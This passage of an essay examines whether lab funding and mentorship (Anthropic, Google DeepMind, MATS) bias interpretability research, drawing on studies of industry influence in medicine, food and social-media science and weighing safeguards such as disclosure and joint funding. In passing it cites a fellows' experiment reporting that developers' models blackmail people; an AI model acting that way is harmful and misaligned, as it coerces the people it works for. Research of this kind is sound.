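For researchers tied to Anthropic, the same calculation gives +5 points. If real figures looked like this, they would be hard to explain by shared evidence, because everyone could read the same papers. If all three groups had fallen by about 10 points, the results on SAEs would be enough to explain the drop, and the labs' funding and mentorship would seem to have made little difference.

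The calculation assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of points, which is doubtful when they start from different levels. In the invented figures, SAE projects fell by half in the Google DeepMind group and by a third among authors with no ties, a smaller contrast than 25 points against 10. It would help to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel over the previous two years.

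Selection is harder to deal with, because by 2025 Nanda may have been picking fellows who already doubted SAEs. One way to separate selection from persuasion is to track only fellows who joined before the announcement and see how their work changes over time.

The comparison would also miss some of the labs' influence. A doctoral student with no ties to Google DeepMind could read its post and drop her SAE project as a result. Because she would be in the "no lab" group, her decision would make the lab's effect on its own fellows look smaller. The method measures only what funding and mentorship add to the effect of publicity, and labs with famous interpretability teams get a lot of publicity.

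Counting SAE papers by publication date can also mislead, because a paper that appears in June 2025 may come from a project that began the previous autumn. The count could stay high for months after researchers had stopped starting new SAE projects. It also matters how a paper uses SAEs. Smith and colleagues still used them to clean their data, but that doesn't show a continued commitment to the method.

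### Approaches that don't depend on a lab's lead

The field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, so it has room for people who reject Nanda's view that its most ambitious aims are probably dead. Gao listed several approaches that developed largely outside the frontier labs' interpretability programmes. One is decomposing a model's weights, which Open Philanthropy had also invited people to work on. Another is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that might explain why training makes a model generalise one way rather than another.

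A third approach is computational mechanics. To predict the next symbol well in a sequence produced by a machine with hidden states, a model has to track how likely each state is. Shai and colleagues found that small models represent these probabilities linearly in their activations. They didn't explain how the models calculate the probabilities, and Open Philanthropy had offered to fund research on that question.

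Much of this research uses tiny models, which outsiders can afford. One reader of Gao's post proposed a new organisation that would fully explain models with one layer, then two, then four. Google DeepMind's team is more sceptical of tiny models. It worries that researchers will study quirks that large models don't have, and it wants a more convincing reason before starting a project that uses tiny ones. A newcomer who wants to start with a one-layer model would therefore probably do better with a mentor elsewhere.

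Others have stayed ambitious without committing to one technique. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because people designed and built them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde of UK AISI and Jaburi, an independent researcher, try to define what would count as a correct explanation of a network, a question with no obvious black-box baseline.

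A company can also have its own reasons to continue. Goodfire, which sells interpretability technology, still argues that researchers can make frontier models understandable. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but it can pay people to work on ambitious ideas without approval from a frontier lab or a foundation.

Some researchers reject the choice between the two camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) credits the pragmatic side with testing its ideas against how models behave, but finds something missing from both sides. It accompanied work on training a separate system to find and describe concepts in a model's activations. Such a system's descriptions may include things the model never represented, a problem described in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. But a student can work on that problem without siding with either Gao or Nanda.

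## Whether researchers who depend on labs stay free to criticise them

A student who takes neither Gao's side nor Nanda's may still hope to work for one of their employers, which gives her a reason to be careful about what she publishes on that company's methods and models. How common this is depends partly on where fellows go after their programmes end.

### Where fellows go

Anthropic reported that over 40% of its first cohort of fellows joined the company full-time. It later put the figure for all past cohorts at over 35%, which would be about 70 people if those cohorts contained nearly all of its fellows. Anthropic says it has helped many more into full-time safety work at other organisations, but it hasn't said how many fellows wanted a job at the company and didn't get one.

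Fellows who wanted a job at Anthropic and didn't get one matter as much as those who were hired, because both had the same incentive to avoid criticising the company during the fellowship. Their chance of being hired, about one in three, is also high enough to influence behaviour. If Anthropic hired nearly every fellow, or almost none, a fellow would have less reason to think that one critical paper could decide whether she was hired.

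In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. MATS later disclosed that two more alumni had given that answer after the cut-off date, which would have raised the share to about 4%. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

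Only 46% of alumni responded, so the true share doing alignment work could be far from the 78% among those who replied. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they did alignment work. The true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were still in the field, and 90% if all of them were. It may well be lower than 78%, because people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

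In an advert for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It did not give a response rate.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a larger study from outside MATS, analysed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits, but he had no formal definition of safety work and called the figure directional. He also covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, so he may have missed some who left the field and removed it from their profiles.

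A commenter asked Clay how many alumni worked at frontier labs. He estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. Labs often treat interpretability as safety research, so he probably left out most of the interpretability researchers. Of these figures, only Anthropic's gives any idea of how often a lab hires the people it has trained.

### How dependence could soften criticism

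Suppose a fellow tests an SAE feature that a lab has publicised and finds that it doesn't respond to the same concept in Polish. She could publish this at once, check two more languages first, put the result in an appendix, or wait until after her job interview. She could have innocent reasons for any of these choices, and she may not know herself why she made the one she did.

References matter even to people who don't want to work at a lab, because the field is small and other researchers are likely to hear a mentor's opinion. In the MATS survey, 39% of alumni said that job recommendations would be valuable to them, and 46% wanted more connections to possible collaborators. A well-known lab researcher can provide both, or decline to without giving a reason.

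A lab can also let an outside researcher's free credits or early access to a model lapse, and she may never learn whether her last paper had anything to do with it. This affects people who test closed models more than those who download Gemma, since Google can't take back weights already on their computers.

Criticism can also help an interpretability researcher's career. Nanda looks for scepticism in the people he selects, and a lab that wants to rely on a monitoring tool has good reason to hire someone who showed how an earlier one fails. This protects researchers who criticise methods more than those who suspect a company of safety washing, as Casper did, because research teams don't hire people for that kind of criticism.

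There is little direct evidence on how such pressures affect a career. *The 'snowball effect'* studies the consequences of taking alcohol-industry money early in a research career. It reports that there has been little research on how people decide whether to seek industry funding, even in fields like tobacco, where the companies' behaviour is well known.

### Unwelcome results and independent careers

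Some people trained by lab researchers have published evidence against the labs' methods. Kantamneni and Engels did so in their paper on SAE probes, but their mentor, Nanda, co-wrote it, so they didn't have to contradict him.

Joseph Bloom is a better example because he was more distant from his former mentor. Nanda mentored him in MATS in winter 2023–24, and Bloom later mentored a project in another training programme that produced the paper *A is for Absorption*. The paper describes a defect in SAEs in which a feature that seems to detect words beginning with a certain letter can fail to activate on some of them, because a more specific feature activates instead. It appeared in 2024, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all still investing in SAEs. Bloom now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute.

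Anthropic features its fellows' blackmail experiment in its advert for new fellows, so the result evidently didn't embarrass the company. Anthropic argues in public that powerful AI is dangerous, and a finding that every developer's models misbehave supports that argument. A paper showing that Anthropic had overstated the safety of a particular Claude model would be a harder test of whether fellows are free to criticise the company.

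Mentorship by a lab researcher doesn't always lead to a job at a lab. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, an organisation that uses singular learning theory to study how models develop during training. He also mentored Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein, who went to Anthropic. Panickssery has since mentored MATS fellows. These examples come from MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, a page of testimonials meant to attract applicants, so they don't show how often each outcome happens.

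Hobbhahn says there that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders first had to get to know and trust each other. An alumnus who answered the 2024 survey thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. If both are right, a programme that relies heavily on lab mentors helped create organisations that can check the labs' work.

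These organisations have some financial ties to the labs. The developers' AI Safety Fund gave Apollo a grant, and OpenAI and Anthropic back the Alignment Project, which Bloom's institute runs. But the British government pays Bloom's salary, and he doesn't need Google DeepMind's approval to keep it.

The best-known cases of pressure in AI research involve company employees. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. On certain subjects, the scientists also had to consult the company's policy and public relations teams. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, said the company had fired her over a paper that highlighted bias in AI.

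Neither case concerned interpretability or an outside researcher. But Abdalla and Abdalla point out that a company's public relations goals also affect academics who write papers with its staff. A MATS fellow's mentor is usually a co-author. If the mentor needs his employer's approval to put his name on the paper, the fellow may in practice need it too, even though she has never signed anything with the company.

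Published criticism is easier to find than suppressed criticism, since a fellow who drops a result that is awkward for a lab doesn't publish a paper about it. Researchers learned how the tobacco industry had influenced science only after lawsuits in the 1990s led to the publication of over 70 million pages of its internal documents, and no comparable collection exists for AI companies.

### What happened in medicine and the food industry

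Medical researchers have compared company-sponsored studies with others for decades. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released one on this subject by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues in 2017. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 papers, each of which compared drug or device studies by who sponsored them.

| What the reviewers compared | Ratio of sponsored to other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
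|---|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favourable to the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results favourable on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of other studies favoured the product, about 76% of sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The interval for harms is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

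By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others, except that they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks on a study's quality couldn't explain.

The choice of comparison is one plausible source. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind does not test whether a competitor's drug works better.

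The pattern may not hold for laboratory science. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* warns that researchers know less about the effects of industry money there than in clinical trials. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, reported larger benefits when they had no company money. The written conclusions did follow the pattern, favouring the statin in 18 of 19 experiments with some industry money and 21 of 28 without it. With so few experiments, that gap could be chance.

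Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 studies of how sponsors influence research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics that different sponsors paid for, seven used companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews. In the comparisons, companies tended to favour research on products and activities they can sell. Food companies, for example, typically pay for work on single nutrients rather than whole diets, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*.

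In an earlier study of projects sponsored by the food industry, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, so the researchers didn't have to falsify anything. But if food companies mostly pay for research on exercise, the public will hear more about that cause than about the companies' products.

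*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies that disagree about whether industry ties skew what universities study. It also points out that researchers asked about outside influences on their agendas may not have noticed them. The same problem applies to MATS fellows who say they would have picked their topic anyway.

### Studies of technology companies and academics

Abdalla and Abdalla, who compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, studied computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched CVs and personal websites for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received such money. The share rose to 84% when they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate school. By this broader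 measure, 32 of the 33 professors who had written about AI ethics or fairness had ties to the companies.

The percentages depend on how one treats the professors who published too little about their funding. The first comparison included 118 of them, and if none had taken company money, the share of professors with company funding would fall from 52% to 29%. The study also counts a summer internship from twenty years ago the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't test whether the money changed anyone's results, and they acknowledge that the tobacco analogy is imperfect because technology companies have arguably done more good than harm.

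A newer study is a closer parallel to interpretability, because social media researchers also need access that companies control. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some related journals. They checked whether any of the 1,210 authors had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

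At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Of the academics who edited the papers, 34% had ties themselves.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers by subject. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms work. In the other three subjects, including mental health, company ties were about as common as in the papers overall. A focus on users would suit a company that preferred to blame them, but the researchers say they can't prove that the money caused it. Companies may have chosen academics who already studied users.

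Company support was also concentrated. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all years of funding and collaboration, and people with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties to a company. A newcomer who wanted an adviser with a strong record in the field and no company ties would have had few choices. Interpretability may have a similar problem, since the labs employ many of its best-known researchers.

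Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied AI research more broadly in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, using the acknowledgements in about 49,800 conference papers. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected. Their higher citation rate may arise because companies pay for better research, pick stronger researchers or publicise their papers well, and citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

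In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) checked 58,687 papers on language technology for authors employed by companies. About 28% had at least one, and the yearly share peaked at 36% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as having a conflict of interest, but they stress that having one doesn't mean acting on it.

Checking papers for company funding and company authors would miss much of the dependence on labs in interpretability. A MATS fellow's stipend comes from philanthropy, so her acknowledgements may name no company even if her mentor works at one. If she writes her next paper alone while waiting to hear about a job at Anthropic, it would have no company author.

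### What carries over to interpretability

It is often unclear which interpretability results a lab would like, unlike in a drug trial, where the sponsor's preference is obvious. A paper against sparse autoencoders would have been awkward for Google DeepMind in 2024 but convenient in 2025, when it had stopped giving them priority. Anthropic might dislike the same paper and welcome one about models that blackmail people. Competition between labs gives some protection to critics of a particular method, because a researcher who annoys one lab may appeal to another, but it doesn't protect people who criticise something all the labs do, such as keeping their best models closed.

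Fellows also tend to study models their sponsor didn't make. An Anthropic fellow who finds a fault in Gemma is testing Google's model, whereas a drug company nearly always pays for trials of its own drug. However, she is often testing her sponsor's method, and some of the company's reputation may depend on that method.

Interpretability researchers have more freedom to choose what they measure than doctors running clinical trials do. They can change the prompts, the layer and the score after seeing their first results, and report the combination that worked. If money or hope biases them, it can affect more of their choices than it could in a trial.

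The evidence from drug research that applies best to interpretability is about comparisons. A lab that tests a steering method only against doing nothing is much like a company that tests its drug only against a placebo. The black-box baselines that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences asked for therefore guard against bias as well as wasted effort. A researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic will find it harder to overstate the usefulness of attribution graphs if her grant requires her to report what plain prompting achieved.

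Researchers could also check interpretability papers for the mismatch between conclusions and results that Cochrane measured. They could collect papers that evaluate SAEs, remove the authors' names and the concluding sections, and ask independent readers to write a conclusion from the tables alone. If authors with ties to a lab that favours SAEs were consistently more positive than these readers, and authors without ties weren't, that would be a sign of bias. The test would not detect bias that kept papers from being written.

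Topic selection is harder to compare. A lie detector would expose faults in the labs' own models, so their interest in lie detection differs from a food company's interest in exercise. A closer parallel would be a shortage of outside work on whether the safety tools that labs already use do what the companies claim. Bias could cause such a shortage, but so could outsiders' lack of access to most of those tools.

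### Safeguards and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. They suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form. In interpretability papers, authors could usefully disclose their mentor's employer, who paid for the stipend and computing, and who suggested the research question.

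Disclosures should also cover what the sponsor did. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, on a second-hand smoke study, recommends that journals make authors describe the sponsor's part in conducting the research and in writing and revising the paper, as *The Lancet* already did. Such detail matters because a lab employee who suggests a topic has less influence on a paper than one who rewrites its abstract.

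Voluntary disclosure works badly, as the social media papers show. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared some editors' CVs with public records, which revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI regulation also had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that journals audit past papers and impose penalties, up to retraction, for hiding a conflict of interest.

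Conferences run by volunteers have little staff time for audits. The most relevant fact a young researcher could disclose may be that she has applied for a job at a lab such as OpenAI, but declaring it would reveal the application to her present employer. Readers may also discount a careful paper because of its author's mentor, which is unfair to a fellow who had few other mentors to choose from. Abdalla and Abdalla don't think disclosure is enough, and favour ending the financial relationships between companies and academics, or at least severely reducing them. In interpretability, this would remove a large share of the experienced teachers.

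A guaranteed right to publish would address open interference by labs. Such interference is a concern in medicine, where Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, report that agreements letting sponsors constrain academic authors are common. A fellowship contract could guarantee the right to publish while letting the lab ask for a delay of, say, 30 days to fix a security hole or remove confidential details, but not change the conclusions. Anthropic's public material on its fellowship doesn't mention such a right. A lab might respond to this guarantee by showing fellows less, and it wouldn't help researchers who decide on their own not to write a paper.

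Including mentors from outside the labs can make fellows less dependent on lab staff for references. MATS already has mentors from labs, government and non-profits. A fellow who has worked closely with two mentors, only one of them at a lab, can ask the other for a reference if the lab mentor is annoyed with her. A mixed pool doesn't guarantee this, because each fellow may still have only one mentor.

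Replacing lab mentors altogether would deprive fellows of experienced advisers. In its 2024 survey, MATS found that the most valuable mentors had more experience and more time for their fellows, and that several of them were safety researchers at labs. A much smaller change would be to keep them and give each fellow a second adviser for an hour every two weeks. For 120 fellows over 12 weeks, this would take 720 hours of other researchers' time.

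Longer grants without a set topic reduce researchers' need to please anyone soon. One MATS alumnus wrote in the survey that working on short-term grants had become too stressful. At $7,680 a month, the rate MATS pays during its extensions, three years would cost about $276,000 before computing costs. This is roughly what Anthropic paid four fellows in stipends at its mid-2026 rate. The same money could support one researcher who is free to follow an awkward result for three years, or pay stipends to four newcomers. The long grant is also riskier, since the funder can't easily stop paying if the work isn't producing results.

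Joint funding can keep a sponsor from influencing the choice of projects or the results. The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit founded in 1980 to study air pollution, gets its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate one reviews the results before the institute publishes them. Regulators and car makers want different answers, so each has a reason to watch for bias towards the other.

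A similar body for interpretability could take equal sums from governments and labs and give neither a say in which applications it funds. The Alignment Project already mixes public and company money, but its funders can score applications. Some evidence from medicine links mixed funding to fewer results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry money favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. The two groups probably tested different sorts of treatment, so the funding may not explain the gap.

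Such an institute would be slow to set up. Because governments and labs both want lie detectors that work, they may not disagree as usefully as regulators and car makers do. The institute would also have to find reviewers in a field where many qualified people have trained under, worked with or applied to the labs. If it paid only for projects, its grant holders would still have to look for permanent jobs afterwards, and many of those jobs would be at the companies whose methods they had been checking.
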